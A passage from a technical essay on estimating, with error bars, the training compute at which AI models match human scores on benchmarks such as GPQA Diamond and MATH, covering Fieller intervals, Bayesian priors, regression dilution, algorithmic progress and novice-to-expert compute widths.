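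Redrawing the human score doesn't solve the problem of a flat curve. The ordinary bootstrap divides by a new slope each time and takes percentiles of the results, so its limits are always finite. In Franz's simulations, its coverage was good when the denominator was clearly different from zero and poor otherwise. A version that Hwang proposed in 1995 avoids this by bootstrapping the gap, measured in standard errors, instead of the crossing. One then replaces the 1.96 in Fieller's equation with the bootstrap value and solves as before. The resulting interval can be unbounded, and the method handles skewed errors better than Fieller's. With fewer than about 15 observations, all the bootstrap methods gave slightly too little coverage, and many human baselines have fewer people than that.

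### A human score is neither exact nor another model

Software for inverse estimation usually offers two settings, and neither fits a human baseline. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban distinguish between a specified average response, which has no error, and one or more new observations (such as the nasturtium weights), which have the same scatter around the curve as the original points. *Heteroscedastic controlled calibration model applied to analytical chemistry* (2008) states the same assumption for the usual calibration model, that every measurement, old or new, has the same error variance.

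Models scatter around a benchmark curve because developers use different data and training methods, while the error in a human score comes from the choice of people and questions, so the two need not be equal. In the 40-model example, the models have a scatter of 8 points and the human score has a standard error of 4 points.

| How one treats the 68% | Variance of the score | Standard error of the crossing |
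|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.22 OOM |
| Human score with its own error | 16 | 0.40 OOM |
| Score of one new model | 64 | 0.70 OOM |

Replacing the variance of the new observation with the square of the human standard error solves this. In the usual formulas, the variance for the average of m new observations is the scatter variance divided by m, so a human variance of 16 corresponds to m = 4, as if the 68% were the average of four new models. If either error is estimated from very few cases, the two also need different t-distributions. A simulation can easily handle this, for example by drawing the human score from a t-distribution based on three people and the curve from one based on 40 models.

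### Bayesian simulation

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is the plausibility assigned to each possible curve and human score before seeing the data. A program then generates thousands of combinations of curve and human score, in proportion to how well they fit the prior and the data. Each combination has its own crossing, and the middle 95% of these crossings form the interval.

This lets one use outside knowledge, such as slopes on similar benchmarks or a review of faulty questions that limits the ceiling. One can also include people as if they were another model. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab does this on its capability scale, although most of its human groups have only two to four scores.

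The drawback is that the prior can determine the upper end. In the earlier case, with a slope of 12 and a standard error of 7, Fieller's method gives no upper end. If the prior requires only that the slope be positive, the simulation gives an upper limit of about 13 OOMs above the average. If it requires a slope of at least 3 points per OOM, the limit falls to about 5 OOMs, even though the data are the same. A good way to check for this is to run the analysis with several reasonable priors and see whether the upper limit moves.

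A narrow prior over curve shapes can also make the results overconfident. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves drawn from a prior, so that it could take the start of a real curve and predict a range of values for the rest. They tested different priors on 16 curves showing double descent, in which a model's error falls, rises and falls again as scale increases. A prior that allowed breaks and rising stretches gave the actual values, on average, about 70 times the probability density that a prior with only one simple falling shape did. The broader prior didn't help on simpler curves from language tasks.

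Lee and colleagues also note that when the observed part of a curve is flat, performance may have reached its limit, or the steep part may not have begun. This ambiguity matters for human baselines. The data fit both possibilities, so a reasonable prior has to allow both. Even Lee and colleagues' broad prior failed on a curve that showed no sign of an approaching reversal.

A more general objection to Bayesian intervals for this kind of problem is the false confidence theorem. It shows that a posterior, the probability distribution obtained by combining prior and data, can regularly assign high probability to certain false statements. *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (2018) demonstrates the effect on a problem related to Fieller's. A simulated 95% range for the crossing is therefore only as trustworthy as its prior, unless a test on artificial data with known crossings shows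 that such ranges contain the true crossing about 95% of the time.

### Human scores that the curve never reaches

An S-curve never reaches some human scores. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists a score of 21.9% on GPQA Diamond for skilled non-experts, people who have or are pursuing doctorates in other fields. This is below the 25% chance floor, so solving the logistic for compute would require the logarithm of a negative number, which has no real value.

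Epoch AI gives models no credit for a right answer in the wrong format, so a curve without a fixed floor might fall as low as 21.9%. But a crossing at that score would reflect formatting mistakes rather than knowledge of science.

Although the curve never crosses the score itself, it may cross other values in the score's interval. If one non-expert answered each of the 198 questions, the binomial standard error is 2.9 points and the 95% interval extends up to 27.7%. The logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% that passes through Llama 3.1-405B's result reaches 27.7% at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Ignoring error in the curve, the inversion interval therefore has an upper end of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and no lower end.

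Even this upper end is doubtful. Epoch AI found that most models below 10²⁴ FLOP barely beat chance, if at all, so the real curve probably stays near the floor for much longer than this logistic does. There is also little reliable data so close to chance. Krajewski and colleagues left out training runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because the noise in those runs disturbed the fit.

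With more answers, the compute interval could become empty. If non-experts had given 1,000 independent answers and still got 21.9% right, the upper end of the interval for their score would be 24.5%. That is below the 25% floor, so no amount of compute would be compatible with the score. An empty interval means that at least one assumption is wrong, not that the crossing is known precisely. The wrong assumption could be, for example, that people who know nothing about these questions should score 25%.

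At the top of the curve, the interval can have no upper end even if the slope in the middle is well known. *Centered Isotonic Regression* (2017) describes this for dose-response studies, which look for the dose at which a given share of patients respond. If one edge of the band around the curve never reaches the target share, the interval for the dose has no finite end on that side. Similarly, if a benchmark curve has an estimated ceiling of 92% with a standard error of 4 points, the lower edge of its band levels off at about 84%. The interval for the compute needed to match any human score above 84% then has no upper end, even if the human score is exact.

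In a simulation, these cases appear as draws without a crossing, for which software often returns an error or a missing value. Discarding them would remove the draws in which people are hardest to match. Franz similarly warns against reporting a ratio only when its interval is finite, because the reported intervals can then have arbitrarily low coverage.

Instead, one should keep every draw and give those without a crossing a place in the order:

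- If the human score is at or above the ceiling, or the curve doesn't rise, count the crossing as infinitely high.
- If the human score is at or below the floor of a rising curve, count it as lower than any amount of compute.

Suppose the 81.2% expert score on GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 5 points, the curve's ceiling is 92% with a standard error of 4 points, and the rest of the curve is known. In about 4.6% of draws, the human score is above the ceiling, so models never match the experts. Discarding these draws gives a 95% interval with an upper end about 1,100 times the median. If they are kept, they fill more than the top 2.5% of the compute estimates, so the 95% interval has no upper end, and its lower end is about a twentieth of the median. The 90th percentile is finite, at about 130 times the median, and can be reported together with the 4.6% of draws that have no match.

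## Errors in the compute figures, and curves that move over time

The examples so far treat each model's training compute as known, but it is often an outsider's estimate, and many developers release too little information for outsiders to make one. The compute needed for a given score also falls from year to year, so the benchmark curve moves while researchers are collecting points for it. Measuring human scores better would not fix either problem.

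### How outsiders estimate training compute

If a developer publishes a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on, outsiders can estimate the training operations as six times parameters times tokens. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For models that use only part of their network for each token, only the active parameters count.

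The other method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the utilization, which is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020 that took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which can do 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Large training runs typically reach 30–50% utilization, which would put the total between 8.1 × 10²¹ and 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI prefers counting operations because it avoids having to guess the utilization.

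Epoch AI labels its compute figures by the width of their 90% intervals. "Confident" figures are accurate to within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" ones to within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones to within a factor of 31. If the errors are normally distributed on the log scale, their standard deviations are about 0.29, 0.61 and 0.91 OOM. The GPT-4 figure is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the training run.

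### The strongest models are often missing

According to Stanford HAI, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of the most compute-intensive recent models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosures and found that training compute was among the topics on which they were most opaque. AI21 Labs, for example, published a training compute figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but none in 2025. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, lists six companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, that earned no points for basic information such as model size, which is needed to count the operations used in training.

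Leaving models out biases the curve when they are missing because they score well for their compute. If the missing models lie further up the same curve, researchers have to extrapolate further, but the curve isn't biased.

As an extreme case, take the earlier example in which scores average 50% at 10²⁵ FLOP, rise 12 points per OOM and scatter by 8 points. Suppose developers keep the compute secret for every model that scores above 60%. The remaining models average 48.4% at 10²⁵ FLOP and 54.3% at 10²⁶, so the slope appears to be 6 points per OOM, half its true value. A line through those two averages reaches a human score of 68% at about 65 times the correct compute.

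In practice, secrecy about training compute depends more on the developer than on the score, so the effect is probably much smaller. The estimate of the compute at which models match humans will still be too high if the secretive developers get better scores from the same compute.

### Regression dilution

Suppose two models each used 10²⁵ FLOP, but a database lists one at 2 × 10²⁵ and the other at 5 × 10²⁴. Their scores haven't changed, so the points have only moved sideways. Over a whole dataset, random errors like these stretch the cloud of points horizontally, and the line through it becomes flatter. Statisticians call this regression dilution. For a straight line, the slope shrinks by the attenuation factor:

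fitted slope = true slope × var(x) / (var(x) + var(error))

Here var(x) is the variance of the models' true log compute, and var(error) is the variance of the errors in its estimates. The formula assumes the errors are unrelated to the models' true compute and scores. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1 OOM and the errors 0.3 OOM, the factor is 1/1.09, or 0.92, so the slope falls by about 8%, from 12 to 11 points per OOM.

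When the slope is flatter, the same difference in accuracy converts to a larger difference in compute. The table shows what happens if all figures in a dataset have the same label, the true spread is 1 OOM, and the true slope is 12.

| Label | Error in log₁₀ C | Fitted slope | Effect of a 5-point error in the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0 | 12.0 | factor of 2.6 |
| Confident | 0.29 OOM | 11.1 | factor of 2.8 |
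| Likely | 0.61 OOM | 8.8 | factor of 3.7 |
| Speculative | 0.91 OOM | 6.6 | factor of 5.7 |

Dilution also moves the crossing. In the earlier example with 40 models, the recorded compute has a standard deviation of 0.8 OOM, and the line reaches the human score 1.5 OOMs above the average, at 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the recorded figures contain errors of 0.3 OOM, the variance of the true compute is 0.64 − 0.09 = 0.55, and the attenuation factor is 0.86. The true slope is then 14 points per OOM, and the true crossing is 1.29 OOMs above the average, at 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Collecting more models wouldn't correct this shift, because the attenuation factor depends on the size of the errors.

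If all the compute estimates assume a utilization that is too high by the same factor, every figure is too large by that factor. This shifts the whole curve to the right without changing its slope, so the estimated crossing compute is too large by the same factor.

### Counting the compute error twice

Most of the compute error is already in the error budget, so adding it as a separate item would largely double-count it. If a model's recorded compute is 0.3 OOM too high, its score looks 3.6 points too low on a line that rises 12 points per OOM. The scatter around the line already includes these apparent differences in score.

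In the 40-model example, the scatter is 8 points. Variances add, so if compute errors contribute 3.6 points, real differences between models contribute about 7.1. The standard error of the fitted line already reflects all 8 points, so adding another 0.3 OOM for compute would count the same error twice.

A developer planning a training run knows its own compute, so it should use the smaller figure of 7.1 points for how far its model might land from the curve. That reduces the standard error for one new model from 0.78 to 0.72 OOM. Dilution and shared errors need separate treatment because neither shows up in the scatter.

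### Why a crossing compute needs a date

A straight line through Llama 3.1-405B, a model from July 2024, reaches the lower expert score on GPQA Diamond, 69.7%, at 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI's o1 scored 77.3% two months after Llama's release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the largest training runs up to 2025 probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so o1 probably used far less than 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

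The line may still fit models built like Llama 3.1, but developers had found better methods. Denain notes that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outscore older models trained with the same compute on GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it scores higher on GPQA Diamond.

Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. On the graph, the benchmark curve moves to the left. If it moves by a OOMs per year, the crossing at time t is

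x(t) = x(t₀) − a(t − t₀)

where x(t₀) is the crossing at some starting date t₀. A crossing compute without a date could therefore mean many different amounts.

### How fast the curve moves

Ho and colleagues estimated the speed from a capability scale that combines many benchmarks. They first measured how much capability rises with the logarithm of compute within families of models that share a training recipe, where extra compute is the main difference. This slope averaged 0.168 over three generations of Meta's Llama models. They then found that capability at fixed compute rose by 0.297 units a year among the leading models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 converts this gain into compute, as in the error-over-slope rule. Because they used natural logarithms, their estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(1.77), or about six, each year.

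The range around this estimate runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall, and most of the uncertainty comes from the slope. The first two Llama generations give a four- to fivefold fall, while Llama 3.1, with its shallower slope, gives about a twentyfold fall. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

| Method used by Ho and colleagues | Fall in compute per year | Shift in OOMs per year |
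|---|---|---|
| Most capable models at each date | 6 times (1 to 50) | 0.78 (0 to 1.7) |
| Most capable models for their compute | 9 times (3 to 40) | 0.95 (0.5 to 1.6) |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10 times (2 to 400) | 1.0 (0.3 to 2.6) |

The last method is the least reliable, because it depends on a few pairs or small groups of models. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. A trend estimated from that pair alone would show compute efficiency improving fivefold every month.

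Other researchers' estimates vary just as much. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports published estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds a tenfold disagreement between sources. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which estimates 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. That estimate includes training after the main run and is based on the models that reach each capability level with the least compute. The threefold figure covers only the main run, for models from 2012 to 2023. The higher figures therefore better suit a crossing on the frontier curve of recent models, and the threefold figure better suits a typical model from the earlier period.

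If compute requirements fall sixfold a year, the crossing moves by 0.78 OOM in a year, which is more than most errors in the human score move it. On GPQA Diamond, where model scores rise 12 points per OOM, that shift equals a 9-point change in the human baseline. A standard error of 4 points in the human score corresponds to 0.33 OOM, or five months of progress. The gap between the two expert scores corresponds to about 15 months. It would correspond to two years if compute requirements fell threefold a year, and seven months if they fell fortyfold.

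### What happens when a fit pools several years

Because the curve relating compute to score shifts over time, fitting one curve to models from several years adds scatter. If the curve shifts by 0.78 OOM a year and models are released evenly over three years, its position across their release dates has a standard deviation of 0.67 OOM. This adds about 8 points of scatter on GPQA Diamond, compared with less than 3 for models released within a single year.

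Pooling also steepens the slope, because newer models tend to have more compute as well as better methods. Suppose the slope at any one date is 12 points per OOM, and progress adds 9.3 points a year at fixed compute. If models with ten times the compute are on average half a year newer, the pooled slope is 12 + 4.7, or about 17 points per OOM, and the extra 4.7 points come from better methods rather than more compute.

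When Ho and colleagues pooled all models with compute estimates, the slope on their capability scale rose about 30%, from 0.168 to 0.22. As a rough guide, if the same correction applied to GPQA Diamond, Denain's 12 points per OOM would shrink to about 9 at a fixed date, and the compute gap between the two expert scores would grow from a factor of 9 to 18. Llama 2 alone has a slope of 0.20, which is within the pooled figure's range of uncertainty.

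Pooling steepens the slope and dilution flattens it, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. Using only models from a single year doesn't fully solve the problem. The *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that laboratories probably choose how much compute to use after testing their methods in smaller experiments. If laboratories with better methods use more compute, the slope is too steep even among models released on the same day.

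The fit could instead include release date as a second variable. Ho and colleagues tried this on their scale and got a twentyfold fall per year, with a range from 7-fold to 40-fold. They trust this estimate less than their main one because compute and release date rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

### The curve may change shape as it moves

All these yearly rates assume that the whole curve shifts by the same distance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models using the Transformer, the design on which today's language models are based, and the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 puts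 the Transformer's advantage at about 77 times.

Most of the smaller improvements they tested, such as changes to how the model represents word order, gave about the same advantage at every scale, and together they were worth less than a factor of 10. Two changes mattered more at larger scale: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data. Together, these two accounted for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a log scale.

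Their experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters and measured loss rather than benchmark accuracy, so the numbers may not apply to GPQA Diamond. But if recent improvements work the same way, the compute needed to match a high human score falls faster than the compute needed to match a low one, and a single yearly rate would be wrong for at least one of the two scores. Ho and colleagues mention the same possibility but had too little data to test it.

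### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining. Many then train it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. This second stage can raise a model's scores a lot while barely changing its position on the compute axis.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Including it moves the model 0.016 OOM to the right, which should raise its score by 0.2 points if the curve rises 12 points per OOM. Any larger gain makes the model appear to jump straight up from the curve. In a fit that doesn't distinguish reinforcement learning compute from pretraining compute, that jump will look like scatter or algorithmic progress.

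Reinforcement-learning compute is growing quickly. OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1. If a developer starting from R1-Zero's 3.75% raised this compute tenfold, total training compute would grow by about a third. Another tenfold increase would more than triple the total, most of which would then be reinforcement learning.

Khatri and colleagues therefore gave this compute its own axis. They kept the pretrained model and training data fixed and fitted

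R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is now only the reinforcement-learning compute. This is the same logistic curve as before, written in terms of C instead of log C. The floor R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid marks the midpoint and B sets the steepness. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of training on mathematics problems, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

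Training with more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. If the human score were 55%, the model would have a finite crossing compute only with this change.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a straight line in log C. They trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps, and continued training to step 350, by which point the models had used nearly twice as much compute. The formulas were almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After step 200, the version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the version also trained on coding levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Both formulas were less reliable on coding and planning tests than on mathematics.

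Both studies hold pretraining fixed within each fit, but a model's score depends on both pretraining compute and reinforcement learning compute. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a larger pretrained model reached a higher ceiling. Many combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning compute can therefore match a given human score, and there is a single amount of compute at which models match humans only if the amount of one kind, or the ratio between the two, is fixed.

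### Which total the crossing refers to

Epoch AI's main compute figure for a model includes its pretraining and that of any existing model the developer built on. Epoch AI records finetuning, meaning further training of a pretrained model in a distinct phase, in a separate column. Reinforcement learning after pretraining fits this definition of finetuning. The 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP figure for Llama 3.1-405B counts only its pretraining, so crossings calculated from it are amounts of pretraining compute.

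Even a total that includes reinforcement learning can leave out compute that contributed to the score. Some small models learn from the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation, and the larger model's training doesn't count towards the small model's total. Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main analysis for this reason, but developers don't always say which models are distilled. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses while answering, so a reasoning model can score higher by thinking for longer while its training compute stays the same.

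The 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP figure is an estimate of the pretraining compute a model would need to match a 69.7% expert score on GPQA Diamond if it were built with mid-2024 methods, without the reinforcement learning that produced o1.

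## Error bars on the compute distance between novice and expert

A single crossing compute depends on the date and on which kinds of compute it counts. Much of this dependence disappears if one reads two human scores off the same curve and takes the distance between their crossings, the novice-to-expert width. On a straight line it is

W = (h_E − h_N) / β

where h_E is the expert score, h_N is the novice score and β is the slope in points per OOM.

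### What cancels

An error of e points in a human score and an error of u points in the curve's height together move a crossing by (e − u)/β. Subtracting the novice's shift from the expert's gives

error in W = [(e_E − e_N) − (u_E − u_N)] / β

If the whole curve is 3 points too high, u_E and u_N are both 3 and the width doesn't change. Sideways errors cancel too. If every compute figure is twice what it should be, both crossings move right by 0.3 OOM. Algorithmic progress moves both crossings left, so the width needs no date as long as the curve keeps its shape. (The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the compute needed for high scores falls faster, in which case the width shrinks over time.)

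Errors in the human scores cancel only when they shift the novice and expert scores by the same amount. If the sampled questions happen to be easy and both groups score 4 points higher, the gap between them doesn't change. Mistakes in the answer key mostly don't cancel. On a four-option test, an expert who knows the right answer loses the point when the key is wrong, but someone who is guessing still picks the keyed option a quarter of the time. These mistakes therefore make the gap look too small.

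Luck and the choice of people affect each group separately, so those errors remain. An error in the slope also remains, and it scales the whole width. If the fitted slope is 10% too shallow, the width is 11% too large, whatever the human scores are.

The paper that introduced MATH contains an extreme example. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021 scored between 3% and 7%, and a straight-line extrapolation put 40% accuracy at about 10³⁵ parameters. Their GPT-2 models gained only 1.5 points from a 15-fold increase in parameters, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, covering the 50 points between their doctoral student and their gold medallist would take 39 orders of magnitude more parameters. Later models reached 40% with ordinary amounts of compute, so the slope measured far below both human scores could not be used to estimate the distance between them.

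### The variance of the width

If the error in the slope is unrelated to the errors in the human scores, the delta method gives

Var(W) = [Var(h_E) + Var(h_N) − 2 Cov(h_E, h_N)] / β² + W² Var(β) / β²

The first term covers uncertainty in the human scores, and it is smaller when the two groups' scores have a positive covariance, such as from shared questions. The second term is the squared relative error of the slope times the squared width, so slope error matters more when the groups are far apart. Franz gives the equivalent formula for any ratio of two estimates.

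### A worked example on MATH

The doctoral student scored 40% on MATH and the medallist 90%, each on 20 problems. At the 17 points per order of magnitude of compute that Denain found on MATH Level 5, this 50-point gap corresponds to 50/17 = 2.94 orders of magnitude, or about 870 times as much compute.

The binomial standard errors are 11.0 points for the student and 6.7 for the medallist, which gives a standard error of 12.8 points for the difference between their scores. Dividing by 17 points per OOM gives 0.76 OOM, so the 95% interval extends about 1.5 OOMs either way. Nearly three-quarters of the variance of the difference comes from the student's score, because a score near 50% has a larger binomial error than one near 100%.

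Denain gives no standard error for the slope. In the earlier example with 40 models, the slope's standard error was about 13% of its value. The MATH trend is noisy, so 20% is a reasonable assumption. That contributes an error of 0.59 OOM (0.2 × 2.94), which combines in quadrature with 0.76 to give 0.96 OOM.

| Errors included | Standard error | 95% interval | As a factor in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
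| Choice of problems | 0.76 OOM | 2.9 ± 1.5 OOMs | 29 to 26,000 |
| Also the slope (20%) | 0.96 OOM | 2.9 ± 1.9 OOMs | 12 to 66,000 |
| Also the choice of people (10 points per group) | 1.27 OOMs | 2.9 ± 2.5 OOMs | 3 to 270,000 |

These figures omit the covariance between the two scores, although both people worked on the same 20 problems. The covariance would be largest if the medallist solved all eight problems that the student solved, which would reduce the standard error of the gap from 12.8 to 11.2 points and the value in the first row from 0.76 to 0.66 OOM. The real covariance is probably smaller, because the medallist's two mistakes were arithmetic slips, which can happen on easy problems as well as hard ones.

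The normal approximation is another weak point. Beyene and Moineddin (2005), in *Methods for confidence interval estimation of a ratio parameter*, tested the delta method and Fieller's method on ratios of proportions. With thousands of people per group, both gave nearly the same limits as a simulation. With 50 to 80 people and rates of 1–10%, both could give negative lower limits for a ratio that can't be negative. A score of 18 out of 20 raises the same concern. One remedy is to calculate the gap's interval from the two Wilson intervals. The medallist's lower limit is 20 points below the medallist's score, and the student's upper limit is 21 points above the student's score. The root of the summed squares of these distances is 29 points, so the gap could be as small as 21 points. The same method gives a high end of 70 points. Counting only uncertainty from the choice of problems, the width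 then runs from 1.2 to 4.1 OOMs, compared with 1.5 to 4.4 under the normal approximation.

Inversion changes the upper end more. With the 20% slope error, it gives 1.4 to 5.6 OOMs instead of 1.1 to 4.8.

### One person per group, and two different tests

The table's last row assumes a standard deviation of 10 points among people within each group. The data can't confirm this, since each group is a single person. The width also depends heavily on who represents each group. One student, whom Hendrycks and colleagues describe as ambivalent towards mathematics, scored 65%. Using that student as the novice halves the width, to 1.5 OOMs. Another participant, who had a perfect score on the AMC 10, a high-school contest, matched the medallist's 18 out of 20, so the width between those two people is zero.

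The doctoral student is also arguably too skilled to count as a novice. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab classifies this student as a "Skilled Generalist", one level above its "Average Human". An ordinary adult would probably score lower on these problems, which would increase the width.

The human scores and the slope also come from different tests, since the 20 problems covered all five levels of MATH and Denain's slope is for Level 5 alone. Level 1 includes the first few problems of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, while problems from the AIME, a much harder invitational contest, are often Level 5. On Level 5 alone, the student would probably lose more points than the medallist, which would widen the gap. If the student lost 20 points and the medallist 5, the gap would be 65 points and the width 3.8 OOMs.

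### Why the width depends on where the scores are

On a straight line, a 50-point gap has the same width anywhere. On a logistic curve it doesn't. The earlier calculation for the two GPQA Diamond expert scores, written as a formula, is

W = (1/k) [ln((h_E − c)/(d − h_E)) − ln((h_N − c)/(d − h_N))]

The width still depends on the floor c, the ceiling d and the steepness k. MATH answers aren't multiple-choice, so we can assume a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%. With a steepest slope of 17 points per OOM, k is 0.68. A 50-point gap is then 3.2 OOMs wide from 25% to 75%, 3.8 from 40% to 90%, and 6.8 from 49% to 99%.

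The curve also changes the errors. At 90% its slope is only 6.1 points per OOM, so the medallist's standard error of 6.7 points becomes 1.10 OOMs. The curve is much steeper at 40%, so the student's standard error of 11.0 points becomes 0.67 OOM. The medallist's score is now the main source of error, whereas the student's was in the straight-line result. Question sampling alone gives an interval of 3.8 ± 2.5 OOMs.

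The width is sensitive to a single arithmetic slip. If the medallist had made one mistake instead of two, the score would have been 95% and the width 4.9 OOMs, more than an OOM larger. If the medallist had made no mistakes, the width would be infinite, because the curve never reaches 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues consider 100% the theoretical score for an expert with enough time, so the width would be infinite for that expert too.

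A novice score near chance causes the same problem at the low end of the scale. The next table pairs the 69.7% expert score on GPQA Diamond with a range of novice scores. The straight line has a slope of 12 points per OOM, and the logistic has a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100% and a maximum slope of 12 points per OOM.

| Novice score | Width on straight line | Width on logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 OOMs | 2.8 OOMs |
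| 35% | 2.9 OOMs | 3.5 OOMs |
| 30% | 3.3 OOMs | 4.7 OOMs |
| 27% | 3.6 OOMs | 6.2 OOMs |
| 26% | 3.6 OOMs | 7.3 OOMs |
| 21.9% | 4.0 OOMs | no crossing |

A novice score of 27% on 198 questions has a binomial standard error of about 3 points. A study of this size can't distinguish 26% from 30%, and those scores are 2.6 OOMs of compute apart on the logistic. The last row is the published score for skilled non-experts. Its width on the straight line is an unremarkable 4.0 OOMs, but only because the line continues below the chance floor, where real models gain almost nothing from extra compute.

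### Human standard deviations per order of magnitude

Another way to estimate the width starts from how widely people differ in skill. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Greenblatt 2025, Redwood Research) estimates that AI gains about one human standard deviation of skill, or perhaps 1.2, per order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute, "with huge error bars". Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra compute, so if methods don't change, ten times the training compute is one OOM of both actual and effective compute.

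The main evidence is exam results. Greenblatt converted the percentiles of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into standard deviations from the human mean and calculated the difference. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, a college admission test, and by 1.9 on AP calculus, with the law and graduate admission tests in between. Greenblatt estimates that the two models differ in effective compute by 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude.

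Turning such rates into widths requires the size of a gap in human skill. Greenblatt assumes that, in a field of two million people, the median employee of an AI company is 1.5 standard deviations above the field's median and the few best researchers are 4.5 above. The table shows this 3-standard-deviation gap divided by each rate.

| Evidence | Standard deviations per OOM | Width of a 3-standard-deviation gap |
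|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, SAT | 0.3 to 0.5 | 6 to 9 OOMs |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, AP calculus | 1.3 to 1.9 | 1.6 to 2.4 OOMs |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3, programming and mathematics contests | about 1 | about 3 OOMs |
| AlphaGo Zero, a Go program | 2 to 4 | 0.8 to 1.5 OOMs |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 | 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs |

The brain-size figure comes from a rough analogy. A brain one standard deviation larger has about 12% more volume, which goes with about 0.3 standard deviations more IQ. A tenfold increase in volume is about 20 such steps, which would be 6 standard deviations of IQ. If a tenfold larger brain corresponds to a tenfold larger model trained on ten times the data, compute grows a hundredfold, and the rate is 3 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. Greenblatt doesn't give this comparison much weight. The AlphaGo Zero figure is read by eye from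 a graph of one training run, and Greenblatt notes that Go programs passed through the human range more slowly than the upper end of that figure implies.

At one standard deviation per OOM, the gap is 3 OOMs, close to the 2.9 from MATH. This only weakly supports the MATH figure, because the rates in the table give widths from half an OOM to 9 OOMs, and the two gaps concern different people. Greenblatt's preferred rate of 1.2 also applies to a future in which AI has already automated AI research, and it assumes that part of each OOM goes into running more copies at higher speed.

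The rate is more useful for judging how much the definition of "expert" matters. In Greenblatt's field of two million, someone 3 standard deviations above the median ranks about 2,700th, and someone 4 above ranks 63rd. Most people would call both of them experts. At 1 to 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, raising the threshold for "expert" from 3 to 4 standard deviations moves the crossing by 0.8 to 1 OOM. Under another rule Greenblatt offers, each OOM improves an AI's rank among professionals 20-fold, and the same change moves the crossing by about 1.3 OOMs. The standard error of the MATH width is 0.96 OOM with slope error included, so redefining "expert" by one standard deviation matters about as much as all the sampling and slope error in that example.

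Some labels appear to be even further apart on the Policy Lab's capability scale, where domain experts are at 2.54, a committee of domain experts is at 2.97 and top performers are at 4.53. Ho and colleagues found a slope equivalent to 0.39 capability units per OOM within families of Llama models. Dividing the gaps by that slope puts the committee 1.1 OOMs above the single expert and the top performer 5.1 OOMs above.

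### When the data can tell the width from zero, or from a rival estimate

The test behind Fieller's method also works for a stated width, W₀. It compares the observed gap in points, D, with the gap that W₀ implies:

z = (D − W₀β) / √(Var(D) + W₀² Var(β))

We reject W₀ if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. *A statistical measure for the skewness of X chromosome inactivation* applies the same test to a ratio of two regression coefficients in genetics.

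When W₀ is zero, the slope drops out. As long as the curve rises, the width is above zero exactly when experts score higher than novices, so error in the slope's size doesn't affect whether the width is above zero. For the student and the medallist, z is 50/12.8, or 3.9. Dividing the width by its full standard error gives only 3.1, because that standard error includes slope error, which is irrelevant here.

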